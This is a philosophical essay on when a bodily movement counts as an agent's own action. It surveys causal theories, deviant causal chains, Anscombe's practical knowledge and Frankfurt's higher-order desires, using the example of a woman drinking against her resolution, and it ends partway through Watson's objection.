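# When a bodily movement counts as an agent's own action

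## What separates something a person does from something that happens to them?

Philosophers of action study what people do, as opposed to what happens to them. They ask what makes behaviour an action, how an agent's reasons explain it, and what it takes for an action to express the particular agent who performs it. An agent, in the broad sense, is any being that can act.

Philosophers usually introduce the subject with a puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953): if a woman raises her arm, what remains when we subtract the fact that her arm goes up? Arms also go up when nobody raises them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm moves because someone tickles her. Whatever remains should be what the sleeper's movement lacks. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume looked for it in a desire or an act of will that causes the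 movement, and many of their successors look for it in an intention.

This form of the puzzle assumes that raising an arm consists of the arm's rising plus some separate ingredient. Elizabeth Anscombe and a number of later philosophers reject that assumption, arguing that action cannot be built out of simpler parts. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but nobody can name a further ingredient that turns being coloured into being red.

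The grammar of a sentence does not settle whether it reports an action. Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, points out that "I drugged the sentry" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form, though only the first reports something the speaker did. "He rolled out of bed" could report an action or an accident. Causing a movement is also not enough to make it one's own action. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a woman who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. The left arm's movement is only an effect of her action, as the light in a bulb is an effect of her turning it on. She controls the right arm directly and the left arm only by way of the right, though it is surprisingly hard to say what "directly" means here.

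Harry Frankfurt thought that philosophers had explained the difference by appealing to capacities that were too sophisticated. In *The problem of action* (1988), first published in 1978, he contrasts the bodily movements that an agent makes with those that occur without the agent making them, and he finds the same contrast in spiders. A spider that walks across a table moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls, they may move in the same pattern without the spider doing anything. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of teaching slides, reconstructs the reasoning. On this reconstruction, the contrast between acting and merely being moved is the same in spiders and in people. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in either case.

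The conclusion does follow, but it depends mainly on the claim of sameness. A defender of intention can reply that walking spiders and signalling drivers are agents of different kinds, and that intention marks the human kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a similar reply. The drawback is that Wittgenstein's question no longer has a single answer for every creature that acts. One reason to accept this drawback comes from Lilian O'Brien's *Intentional agency* (2019), which argues that a category of intentional agent wide enough to include both insects and adult humans would support few interesting generalisations. But this argument concerns which categories are useful, and it doesn't challenge Frankfurt's observation that the walking spider is doing something.

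### One movement, four histories

A woman who has resolved to stop drinking is holding a glass of wine at a party. The glass rises to her lips, and she swallows some. This movement could have come about in four different ways.

- **The jolt.** A friend stumbles against her elbow and knocks the glass up to her mouth.
- **The habit.** She is deep in conversation and lifts the glass as she has at parties for twenty years. She notices only when she tastes the wine.
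- **The craving.** She knows exactly what she is doing. She wants the drink, wishes she did not want it, regards the wanting as an intruder, and gives in to it.
- **The decision.** She thinks about the evening and about her resolution, concludes that one glass is worth it, and drinks.

The four cases might look the same to somebody watching from across the room, but people would ordinarily say quite different things about her in each, and they would be answering different questions. One is whether her drinking is an action at all. Another is whether it is fully her own, in the sense that it expresses her own stance. A third is whether it is fair to blame her for it.

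The jolt is the easy case, at least as far as action is concerned, because her friend makes the glass move and she does not lift it. The habitual sip is harder to classify. In *Identification and externality* (1988), Frankfurt considers someone who drums his fingers on a table, idly and without attention. The drummer is not passive, since he moves his fingers himself, but Frankfurt declines to call the drumming an action, because he reserves that word for events that involve the higher human faculties. This is in tension with his example of the walking spider, which was supposed to show that the difference between acting and being moved does not depend on such faculties. The difficulty is partly about what the word "action" means. If an action is simply something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens in or to it, then the drumming and the absent-minded sip both qualify. It remains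 open whether the agent is involved enough in such a sip for it to count as fully hers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele argues that an agent who acts on a motive she disowns still takes part in what she does, only in a defective way. The woman who drinks the wine rejects the craving that moves her, but the drinking still seems to be something she does. Nobody pushed her arm, and she could describe what she was doing while she did it. Whether the drinking also expresses her is a further question, and much of the dispute about agency concerns what more that would take.

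### Attributable and accountable

Gary Watson separated the other two questions in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's notes on the paper, quotes him at length. On Watson's account, conduct is attributable to someone when it can be judged in a way that also judges the person "as an adopter of ends". Someone who calls a piece of work shoddy in this sense is also finding fault with the worker. Watson calls such judgements aretaic, from the Greek word for excellence, because they concern virtues and vices. They can be favourable or unfavourable, and making one does not require doing anything further to the person judged.

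Holding someone accountable goes beyond attributing conduct to her. It means making demands on her and treating her as liable to sanctions, which can include resentment and indignation, if she fails to meet them. Control matters here because Watson thinks it unfair to sanction people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid the sanctions. For attributability, lack of control matters only as a sign that the conduct did not come from the agent in the right way. So while other theories explain the effect of hypnosis by saying that the victim loses control, Watson has to explain how hypnosis stops the resulting conduct from being the victim's own.

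Watson also considers a person whose bad conduct comes from his character, but whose character was ruined by forces beyond his control. The conduct is attributable to this person, but Watson suggests that others hesitate to blame him because they think he has already suffered too much.

The drinking woman also illustrates the gap between attributability and accountability. Suppose she made her resolution privately and owes nobody an account of it. In the decision case, her drinking is as attributable to her as anything she does, and a friend may think her weak or sensible for it. But it is not obvious that anyone has the authority to demand that she abstain, and without that authority there is nothing to hold her accountable for. In the craving case, her family may have every right to expect sobriety, and the dispute will be about whether she could have resisted.

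Watson drew the distinction partly to answer Susan Wolf. Wolf had objected that theories which tie responsibility to self-expression capture only a shallow kind of responsibility, the kind we assign when we trace damage to a defect in an animal or a machine. In her view, deep responsibility requires the ability to revise one's values in light of what is true and good. Watson replied that a person's relation to her conduct is more than causal, since in adopting an end she takes a stand that she must be ready to defend. Some philosophers reject the distinction and hold that there is only one kind of moral responsibility. In *Responsibility and the shallow self*, Samuel Reis-Dennis (2017) challenges a related assumption by arguing that anger and resentment can be justified even when an act reveals nothing significant about the agent's deep self, her judgements or the quality of her will. If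 he is right, the woman's family could fairly be angry about the absent-minded sip without first showing that it revealed anything about her, and accountability would not always presuppose attributability in the full sense.

### Desires, values, intentions and reasons

On O'Brien's account, a desire represents a way things could be and motivates behaviour that would make them so, unlike states whose function is to represent how things are. To value something is to treat it as worth pursuing, which on most views is more than desiring it. Davidson imagines a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks, even when he yields, that it would be worth doing. He desires to drink the paint without valuing it. The woman in the craving case is in roughly the same position with the wine, whereas in the decision case she has come to think the glass worth having.

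An intention is a commitment to do something, which settles deliberation and guides conduct. A person can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, yet not set out for the dentist until they intend to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain why many philosophers no longer treat intentions as mere combinations of desire and belief. Luca Ferrero's *Intention* recounts that Davidson at first denied that intentions were separate mental states but later changed his mind. The woman's resolution is a long-standing intention, which she acts against in the craving case and reconsiders in the decision case.

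"Reason" is also ambiguous. A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acted on. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. In Davidson's example, someone steps on your toes because he believes you stepped on his. His belief explains what he did even if it is false, but if you never stepped on his toes, the supposed injury doesn't justify his action. The woman who decides to drink may have the motivating reason that she thinks the wine will calm her. Her doctor's warning may be a strong normative reason against drinking even if she never thinks about it.

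Philosophers disagree about where normative reasons come from. Constructivists think they depend on what follows from the standpoint of an agent who values things, not on facts independent of that standpoint. On this view, the doctor's warning gives the woman a reason because of what follows from her valuing something, perhaps her health or the people who depend on her. Constitutivists think some norms bind agents because following them, or aiming to, is part of being an agent. They think action is like chess in some respects. A chess player cannot sensibly ask why the rules should matter to her game, since without them she would have no game. Christine Korsgaard holds both views and concludes that a movement is fully an agent's action only when the agent acts as a unified whole.

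### One act under several descriptions

"Intentionality" has two senses that are easy to confuse. An act is intentional when someone does it on purpose, while a mental state is intentional, in a technical sense, when it is about something. The woman's belief that her glass contains wine is intentional in the second sense because it is about the glass, although she did not form it on purpose.

Whether someone did something intentionally depends on how we describe what they did. In Davidson's best-known example, a man comes home and flips a switch. By doing so, he turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one act with four descriptions. The man intentionally flipped the switch but did not intentionally alert the prowler, even though these were the same act. Likewise, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally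 kill Polonius, who is that man. Actions therefore can't be divided into intentional and unintentional ones, since the same act would belong in both groups.

Other philosophers, following Alvin Goldman, count several acts where Davidson counts one. They say that the man's act of flipping the switch generates another act, alerting the prowler. On both views, alerting the prowler is something the man did.

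Davidson proposes that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what he did was intentional under some description. He illustrates this test with three ways of spilling coffee. In the first, someone spills the coffee on purpose. In the second, he means to empty his cup but wrongly thinks it holds tea. He spills the coffee unintentionally, but the spilling is still his action because he emptied the cup on purpose. In the third, someone else jiggles his hand. He can truly say "I spilled the coffee", but the spilling is not his action because it was not intentional under any description.

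Effects that an agent foresees but does not aim at are harder to classify. Ferrero describes an electrician who flips a switch only to test a circuit, knowing that the bulb will light up the room but not caring whether it does. Davidson's account does not obviously settle whether she illuminates the room intentionally. The same doubt arises when the woman drinks for the taste, knowing that doing so will break her resolution.

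The absent-minded sip is a harder case for the test. If there is no description under which she lifted the glass on purpose, the test excludes the sip from her actions, as it does the jolt, even though nobody moved her arm this time. Maria Alvarez and John Hyman, in *Agents and their Actions*, reject the requirement and hold that some human actions are not intentional under any description. A defender of Davidson might answer that even a distracted drinker dimly meant to take a sip. Perhaps she did, but without an independent account of what it is to mean to do something, the same answer could be given for any twitch one wanted to count as an action.

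Davidson's test identifies actions by appeal to intention, which he remarked was "to analyse the obscure by appeal to the more obscure". He saw that the test didn't explain what makes it intentional when the man at the switch flips it. The most widely held answer is the causal theory of action, which says that the man's desires and beliefs must cause the movement in the right way.

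## Must the movement be caused by the agent's own desires and beliefs?

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries believed that a person's reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* illustrates their view with the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". They thought the sentence could make Gilbert's kneeling intelligible without naming his decision as the cause. Davidson agreed that reasons make actions intelligible, but he argued that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action. Most philosophers of action came to agree with him.

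For Davidson, the reason for which someone acts consists of a desire and a belief, a pair he calls a primary reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who went to Gus the Barber because he wanted a haircut and believed that he could get one from Gus. The desire is for actions that have a certain property, and the belief is that this action has that property under a particular description. Larry therefore had a primary reason for going to Gus but none for wearing down his shoes on the way. The word "desire" is used broadly here for what Davidson calls a "pro attitude", which can be a passing fancy, an economic prejudice or a sense of duty.

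A primary reason is a pair of mental states, so it is not quite the same as a motivating reason, which in Larry's case is that Gus cuts hair. Some philosophers object that reasons are facts and so cannot be the mental causes that Davidson needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, a causal theorist can accept that reasons are facts. Larry's reason is what his belief represents, and the belief causes his action.

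### The haircut and the soda

Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. This desire and belief would make the trip to Gus just as sensible as his desire for a haircut and the matching belief do, and he has all of them when he sets out. But he goes for the haircut and not for the soda. Davidson says the haircut is Larry's reason because his desire for it, together with the matching belief, caused him to go, and his desire for soda did not. Philosophers now call the demand for a different explanation "Davidson's Challenge".

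This challenge does not prove the causal account. Davidson says the best argument for such an account is that, without a satisfactory alternative, it alone promises to explain how reasons and actions are connected. A critic might add that people often can't tell which of two reasons moved them, and that sometimes there may be no fact of the matter. But the challenge needs only one clear case in which someone has two reasons and acts on only one of them, and there seem to be many such cases.

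Davidson's opponents thought they could explain actions without saying that the agent's desires and beliefs caused them. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm to signal a turn. On this view, we understand the movement when we see that it fits a pattern in which the driver is approaching a turn, knows he ought to signal, and knows that raising an arm is how one signals. Davidson replied that this gives the driver a reason to raise his arm but doesn't show that he raised it for that reason. Everything in the pattern could also be true of a driver who was waving to a friend.

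Melden also argued that reasons could not be causes. One of his arguments was that causes must be logically independent of their effects, whereas nobody can intentionally signal without wanting or intending to signal. Here he confuses events with the words we use for them. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things, and one causes the other.

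Another objection was that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want haircuts go to barbers. Davidson answered that we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may use different concepts from the ones we use to describe the case. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, we would not look for a law about newspaper pages to connect them. Similarly, the law that covers Larry's walk may be a law of neurology.

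Finally, Melden worried that if desires caused our behaviour, we would be helpless victims of what goes on inside us. Davidson thought this worry came from assuming that every cause needs an agent, so that if Larry did not cause his own action, something else must have imposed it on him. But some causes have no agents, and Larry's desire for a haircut can cause him to walk down the street without another agent forcing him to.

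These replies answer objections to the claim that reasons cause actions. They don't show that behaviour is an action whenever a desire and a belief both cause it and give the agent a reason for it.

### The climber and the killer

In "Agency" (1971), Davidson argued that all our actions are bodily movements, described in various ways. Zárdai, in *Agents in Movement*, quotes his conclusion: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." Davidson meant "bodily movement" generously enough to include standing still and doing sums in one's head. If we combine this with the idea of a primary reason, we get a simple causal theory of action:

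> A bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if the agent has a desire and a belief that together give the agent a reason to make that movement, and that desire and belief cause it.

The "only if" half makes such a cause necessary for intentional action, and the "if" half makes it sufficient. Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson's 1963 paper commits him only to the "only if" half. Davidson hoped at the time that somebody would also find sufficient conditions. He had given up that hope by the time he published "Freedom to Act" in 1973, and the following example shows why.

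A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack, and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip, and they caused it to loosen, so the simple theory implies that he let go intentionally. But he never chose to let go, and his hands slipping doesn't seem to be even an unintentional action, as treading on somebody's foot by accident would be.

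Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the right mental states cause the right movement in a way that does not make it an action. The example also weakens Davidson's answer to his own challenge, which was that causation separates the reason for which someone acts from the other reasons they have. The climber's wish to be rid of the weight causes his hands to loosen, but it is not a reason for which he loosens them. So "because" in "he acted because he wanted to" must mean more than causation.

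Davidson's 1973 paper has another example that is easy to confuse with this one. A man shoots at somebody he wants to kill and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Unlike the climber, this man certainly acts, because he fires the gun on purpose. The only doubt is whether his act is also intentional under the description "killing". A natural solution is to require that the result come about more or less according to the agent's plan, and the stampede was not part of this man's plan. "More or less" is needed because a killer who aims at the heart and hits the neck still kills on purpose. This solution doesn't help with the climber, since the causal chain goes wrong inside his body, before he has done anything whose results we could compare with a plan.

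We could add to the simple theory that the desire and belief must cause the movement "in the right way" and leave the details to science. Philosophers of perception do something similar when they say that we see a lamp only if it causes our experience in the right way, without explaining how eyes work. Speaks asks whether this would leave Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. I think it would, or nearly so, unless somebody can say what the right ways have in common.

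### Keeping the chain on course

Alfred Mele proposes that an intention must be the proximate cause of the movement, with nothing else between them. This condition excludes the case of Davidson's climber, who never forms an intention to let go. But suppose he does form one, and horror at his decision makes his hands go slack before he can carry it out. Mele can say that the horror comes between the intention and the movement. However, nerve signals and muscle contractions come between intention and movement in every ordinary action too. We would need to know why they are part of carrying out an intention while the horror interrupts it.

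Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith answer that question by requiring that a movement be sensitive to changes in the agent's situation and information. A climber who let go on purpose would open his fingers wider if the rope were sticky, and if he noticed that a safety latch tied the rope to his hips, he would deal with the latch. The frightened climber's hands would go slack in the same way in either case. Nerve signals preserve this sensitivity and horror destroys it, so the proposal can distinguish between them, which Mele's cannot.

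Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, distinguishes two things that "sensitivity" might mean, using two basketball players who each have some control over their throws. One can succeed despite changes in her circumstances, sinking an ordinary free throw when she is tired, when the air is cold, or when the court is outdoors. The other can vary her throw to suit her aim, swishing the ball or bouncing it in off the backboard as she chooses, but only in very precise conditions.

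Kelley thinks that even the frightened climber has a little control, at least if he intended to drop his partner. If he had intended to hold on, he would not have let go, and in many similar situations his intention to drop his partner would still have frightened him into letting go. On this view, whether the drop is an action depends on how much control an action requires. But these facts seem to show only that his intention affected whether his partner fell, which we knew already, and not that he had any control over his hands. A defender of the sensitivity proposal should require a closer match between what the agent aims at and how the movement unfolds.

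In *The problem of action*, Frankfurt argues against causal theorists that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it is going on, not on what happened beforehand. He compares the agent to a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver may be happy with its speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he still guides the car because he is ready to step in, which the frightened climber is in no position to do.

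Frankfurt meant this as an alternative to the causal theory. The slides *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* quote a further argument he made against that theory. If actions differ from mere happenings only in their causes, then people who know that they are acting must know it by understanding how their movements came about, not by being aware of what is happening now. That seems an odd way to know that one is raising one's arm. But Kieran Setiya shows how a causal theorist can adopt the idea of guidance. He requires the agent's desire both to start the movement and to keep guiding it towards what the agent wants. This cause operates during the movement, so awareness of what is happening now could include awareness of the cause.

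Appealing to guidance also raises problems. Our pupils adjust to the light, but we don't guide them, so Frankfurt has to distinguish guidance by the person from guidance by a mechanism inside the person. Kelley suggests that the difference is whether one of the agent's aims directs the process. Kelley also points out that some actions leave no time for correction, as when a frog shoots out its tongue to catch a fly. If the frog acts, continuing guidance is not necessary for action, though it may still be the best explanation of what the climber lacks.

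### When somebody else does the moving

Suppose that a neurophysiologist can read a patient's intentions from her brain. Whenever she intends to move her arm, he decides to stimulate her nerves so that her arm makes the movement she intends. If she had intended a different movement, he would have produced that one. Peacocke devised this kind of case, which poses a problem for the proposal that he, Bishop and Smith share. The arm's movement is as sensitive to her intentions as the proposal could require, yet the neurophysiologist seems to be moving her arm, much as the boy with the strings moves the spider's legs.

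Ruling out every causal route that runs through another person's decisions seems too strict. A patient with a damaged nerve might ask an assistant to pass its signals along. If the assistant does this faithfully, it is natural to say that the patient raises her own arm, with help.

In Kelley's solution, whether the agent controls the movement depends on whether he uses the other person as a means. In Kelley's version of the case, a patient intends to kick, and a doctor who has secretly read his mind taps his knee with a hammer. The doctor is skilled enough to bring about the kick despite obstacles, but the patient doesn't control it, because he isn't using the doctor. If the patient had known about the doctor and had set out to kick by means of the tap, both of them would have controlled the kick, though in different ways and to different degrees.

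This gives the right result for the assistant. People don't ordinarily use their own nerves as a means either, since most know very little about them. Kelley allows for this by treating what happens inside the agent's own mind and body differently from what happens outside. That makes a great deal depend on where the body ends. Suppose a computer chip does the neurophysiologist's job and the patient knows nothing about it. It is hard to see why her arm's movement should be her own action if the chip is under her skin but not if it is on a nearby table. A more important difference may be that the neurophysiologist decides each time whether to go along with her intention, whereas the chip makes no such decisions. In any case, we can't tell from sensitivity alone whose action a movement is.

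### Actions without mental causes

Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), explains intentional action by the agent's knowledge of what he is doing. She describes a man moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why again, he says he is pumping water into a house, and then that the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people who live there. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing, and together they show how he thinks the means serve his end. If he answered one of these questions with "I was not aware I was doing that", he would not be acting intentionally under that description.

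Anscombe calls this practical knowledge, and she thinks the man has it without observing himself. Following Aquinas, she says it is "the cause of what it understands". She means what Aristotelians call a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, as an architect's design makes bricks and timber a house. If the man means to pump and his hand slips off the handle, the mistake is in his performance, not in his judgement about what he was to do.

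This approach has an attractive answer to Davidson's Challenge. Larry understands his walk as a way of getting a haircut, and that understanding doesn't include buying soda. The approach also handles the climber without appealing to "the right way". The climber finds out that his hands have gone slack much as a bystander might, and if asked why he was letting go, he would say that he wasn't. The approach also suits actions that take a long time. A woman can still be writing a letter while she cooks a snack, because her understanding of herself as writing a letter brings her back to the desk.

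Davidson's best-known objection concerns a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, and he may not even believe that it is. But Davidson says that if ten legible copies are coming out, the man is making them intentionally. So a person can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.

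A follower of Anscombe can reply that the man at least knows that he is writing and that he is trying to make copies. That is true, and perhaps nobody acts intentionally without knowing what they are doing under some description. But Anscombe's account was meant to identify the descriptions under which an act is intentional, and "making ten copies" is one of them even though the man does not know that he is making ten. Her followers could instead deny that he makes the ten copies intentionally, but this is hard to believe, because he wanted ten copies, knew how to get them and got them by the method he chose.

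Practical knowledge does not clearly solve the case of the neurophysiologist either. His patient would say, without hesitating or looking, that she was raising her arm. But she can know this only if it is true, and whether it is true is in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think rival accounts face problems parallel to that of deviant causal chains, and this seems to be such a problem.

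Other philosophers explain actions by their goals and deny that such explanations reduce to causal ones. To meet Davidson's Challenge, Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon appeal to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Mary eats some asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. Similarly, if Larry would have gone to Gus even if Gus had run out of soda, but not if Gus had stopped cutting hair, then he went for the haircut.

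The test fails when the agent has a second reason that would have moved her in the absence of the first. Suppose Mary eats asparagus thinking only of her health, but would have eaten it for its taste if it had been unhealthy. She still eats it for her health, even though she would have eaten it anyway. A causal theorist can point to what actually led her to eat it. Löhrer and Sehon can say that her action is directed at health and that nothing more basic explains this, but that leaves unexplained the difference between acting on one reason and merely having another. Even where the test works, the causal theorist can fairly ask what in Mary makes it true that she would have acted differently.

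On Kelley's own theory, a movement is an action when the agent controls it, and control need not be causal. An agent controls a movement when she aims at it, her success is no accident, and her aim is part of the explanation of that success. The last condition excludes processes like digestion, which can be reliable without being controlled. Someone who feels her stomach gurgling and starts aiming to digest does not control her digestion, because her aim does not help explain its success. An agent's aim usually explains the movement by causing it, but Kelley allows exceptions, such as a person who pleases God simply by aiming to do so. On this view, the desires and beliefs in Davidson's account provide one of several kinds of control.

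One objection is that someone can act without any such control. In an earlier argument about moral responsibility, Frankfurt imagined a bystander who would step in if an agent were about to choose differently, but who never needs to. Di Nucci claims that this argument is incompatible with Frankfurt's later account of guidance. The same kind of bystander threatens Kelley's theory. He could be ready to block an agent's arm from rising if her aim or circumstances changed in the slightest, but if he never stepped in, she would still seem to raise it. Kelley replies that we should ask what would happen without the bystander. This is reasonable, because an idle bystander does not change how the agent is moving her arm.

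Control is a better candidate than Davidson's belief-desire pairs for what spiders and people have in common when they act, provided spiders can have aims. But it poses little challenge to Davidson's account of people acting for reasons. Someone who says that Larry's aim of getting a haircut explains his walk, and that his wish for soda does not, still has to say what kind of explanation this is. Causation remains the most convincing answer in Larry's case.

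### The four glasses of wine

All these theories agree that the jolt is not the woman's action, since neither her wants nor her understanding of what she is doing has anything to do with it. If the thought of drinking had made her hand shake so badly that wine splashed into her mouth, her case would be like the climber's, and the simple causal theory would wrongly count the swallow as intentional.

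The accounts disagree about the habitual sip. On Anscombe's account, the woman did not drink intentionally, since she could truthfully say she was not aware of drinking. A follower of Davidson who thinks she dimly meant to drink would have to find a desire and a belief that caused the sip. Frankfurt's guidance account fits the case more easily, because her hand adjusts to the weight of the glass and brings it to her mouth. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reports that philosophers have recently developed Frankfurt's view precisely to cover habitual and automatic actions, but it finds their versions problematic and prefers Anscombe's approach. For Kelley, the answer would depend on whether an aim the woman was not conscious of directed her hand, and whether that aim was really hers. Most plausibly, the sip was her action but not an intentional one. If so, an action need not have the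 kind of cause Davidson describes, even if an intentional action must.

Drinking out of craving is an intentional action on every one of these accounts. The woman wants the wine and believes that it is in her glass, and this desire and belief cause her to drink. She could stop the glass halfway, and she knows what she is doing and why. Kelley also counts it as an intentional action when an addict buys a drug while wishing not to want it. Drinking after a decision is intentional for the same reasons, except that the woman has thought about it first.

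Davidson's theory treats the craving and the decision alike, because both desires are hers in the sense that they occur in her, and each causes her drinking in the right way. Yet she regards the craving as alien to her, and David Velleman takes such cases to show that the theory leaves out the agent. If there is a sense in which only the decision is fully hers, it must depend on how she relates to the desires that move her.

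## Which desires count as the agent's own?

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt proposed that the craving and the decision differ in how the woman wants to be moved. She wants the wine in both cases, but in the craving case she also wants that desire not to move her to act. Frankfurt thought that only human beings have desires about their own desires, and that having them explains how someone can act on a desire she really has and still sensibly say that it moved her against her will.

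### Three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. Frankfurt uses "will" for the first-order desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have some first-order desire.

A person can have a second-order desire, a desire to have a certain desire, without wanting that desire to move her to act. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. He wants to feel the craving, but he doesn't want it to make him take the drug. Someone who wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, by contrast, has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Frankfurt thinks that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

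Frankfurt then describes three people with the same physiological addiction, all of whom will take the drug whatever happens. The first hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. Rostbøll points out that we can't describe this unwilling addict as not wanting the drug, since then he would not be an addict. The addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and his second-order volition is that the desire to refrain should win. In forming that volition, he identifies with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the desire for the drug. When he gives in, he is still doing something he wants to do, but Frankfurt thinks he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own.

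The second addict is a "wanton", Frankfurt's word for a creature with no second-order volitions. He may feel the same conflict, and he may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and says that adults act wantonly some of the time.

The third addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt says this willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. As Scanlon explains, the craving matches his second-order volition only by luck. Yet Frankfurt thinks the addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made the desire his own. So on this theory a desire can be a person's own even if he cannot resist it.

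According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not entirely clear whether Frankfurt meant to replace the causal theory of action or extend it. Extending it seems better. The causal theory already counts the woman's drinking out of craving as an intentional action. Her second-order volition bears on whether the action is fully hers, and it is not fully hers because she wants the craving not to move her to act. When she sips absent-mindedly, she is a wanton for that moment.

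### Why should the higher desire speak for her?

Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that second-order volitions are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict gives none of the desires a special standing. Suppose the woman wants her craving not to move her to act, but is also tired of policing herself at parties and wishes she could lose that second-order desire. If the higher-order desire always counts as the agent's own, this third-order wish takes precedence over her second-order desire, and a fourth-order desire could take precedence over the wish. If the third-order wish does not count as her own, it is hard to see why the second-order volition did. She might also not care which of her second-order desires prevails, and then she would be a wanton about those.

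Frankfurt anticipated the difficulty in 1971, writing that when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question remains. Watson thought this reply was either arbitrary or fatal to the theory. If "decisively" only means that she refuses to go any higher, her refusal gives the desire no authority. If the commitment itself provides the authority, she could commit herself directly to a course of action, such as staying sober, and the second-order volition would be unnecessary. Adrian Piper makes a similar complaint in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, that deciding no question remains does not answer the question.

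Frankfurt tried again in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the result, then check the check, and so on without end. She normally stops when she is confident that further checks would give the same answer, and stopping there is not arbitrary. Likewise, a person can stop examining her desires when she finds no conflict in herself and expects that further reflection would reveal none, and Frankfurt calls such a person wholehearted.

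This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but the comparison doesn't show that wholeheartedness makes a desire hers. The column has a correct total no matter how confident anyone is about it. If there is likewise a fact about which desire is hers, and her confidence is only evidence of it, then wholeheartedness doesn't explain what makes the desire hers. If there is no such fact, it is unclear what she is confident about.

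In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt dropped the appeal to confidence and required only that the person be satisfied with her higher-order desire. By satisfaction he meant the absence of any inclination to change her condition, not a further desire or judgement. Because satisfaction isn't an attitude, the question of whether she endorses it doesn't arise, and the regress stops.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, treats identification as the normal condition of a person's mind. On his view, most of our desires are our own unless we do something to disown them. He says we may accept a desire "in weary resignation", without approving of it or feeling proud of it. This is a large change from his 1971 theory, on which a person made a desire her own by forming a volition about it.

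Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction also makes identification rather easy. Suppose the woman with the wine stops resisting because she is exhausted and has given up on herself. She no longer has any inclination to change, so the craving seems to become hers just when she has least to do with what happens. Someone whom others have conditioned to be content would also be satisfied in Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt accepts this second result. He thinks people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, however they came to have them, and that a person's inner harmony could even result from blind chance. The exhausted woman is a more awkward case for him because she hasn't taken responsibility for anything. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, also questions how far these later ideas solve the original problem. Michael Bratman's solution appeals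 instead to a person's long-standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons.

Frankfurt's view is most persuasive for desires that nobody would want to defend. He imagines that a desire to kill his beloved son comes to him out of the blue and horrifies him. He denies that this desire gives him even a weak reason to kill him that is outweighed by his love for the boy. In his view, a desire does not by itself give anyone a reason, and the person who has it must decide whether to accept it or shut it out. He compares desires that a person has shut out to bodily spasms, and says that if she cannot resist one, it controls her as a tyrant would, without legitimate authority.

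Frankfurt says that we stop being responsible for a tendency, and for what it leads us to do, if we both renounce it and struggle conscientiously against it. The woman at the party regards her craving as an intruder but gives in to it. If she didn't struggle, it is doubtful that her disapproval is enough to excuse her, since a theory on which it was enough would make it very easy to be excused.

### Wanting and valuing

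Watson thought Frankfurt had divided the mind in the wrong place. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires should move them. They may settle on something they had no desire to do until they thought of it. They form any second-order volitions afterward. If the woman concludes that she ought to stay sober, her reasons for staying sober are also reasons for wanting the craving not to move her to act.

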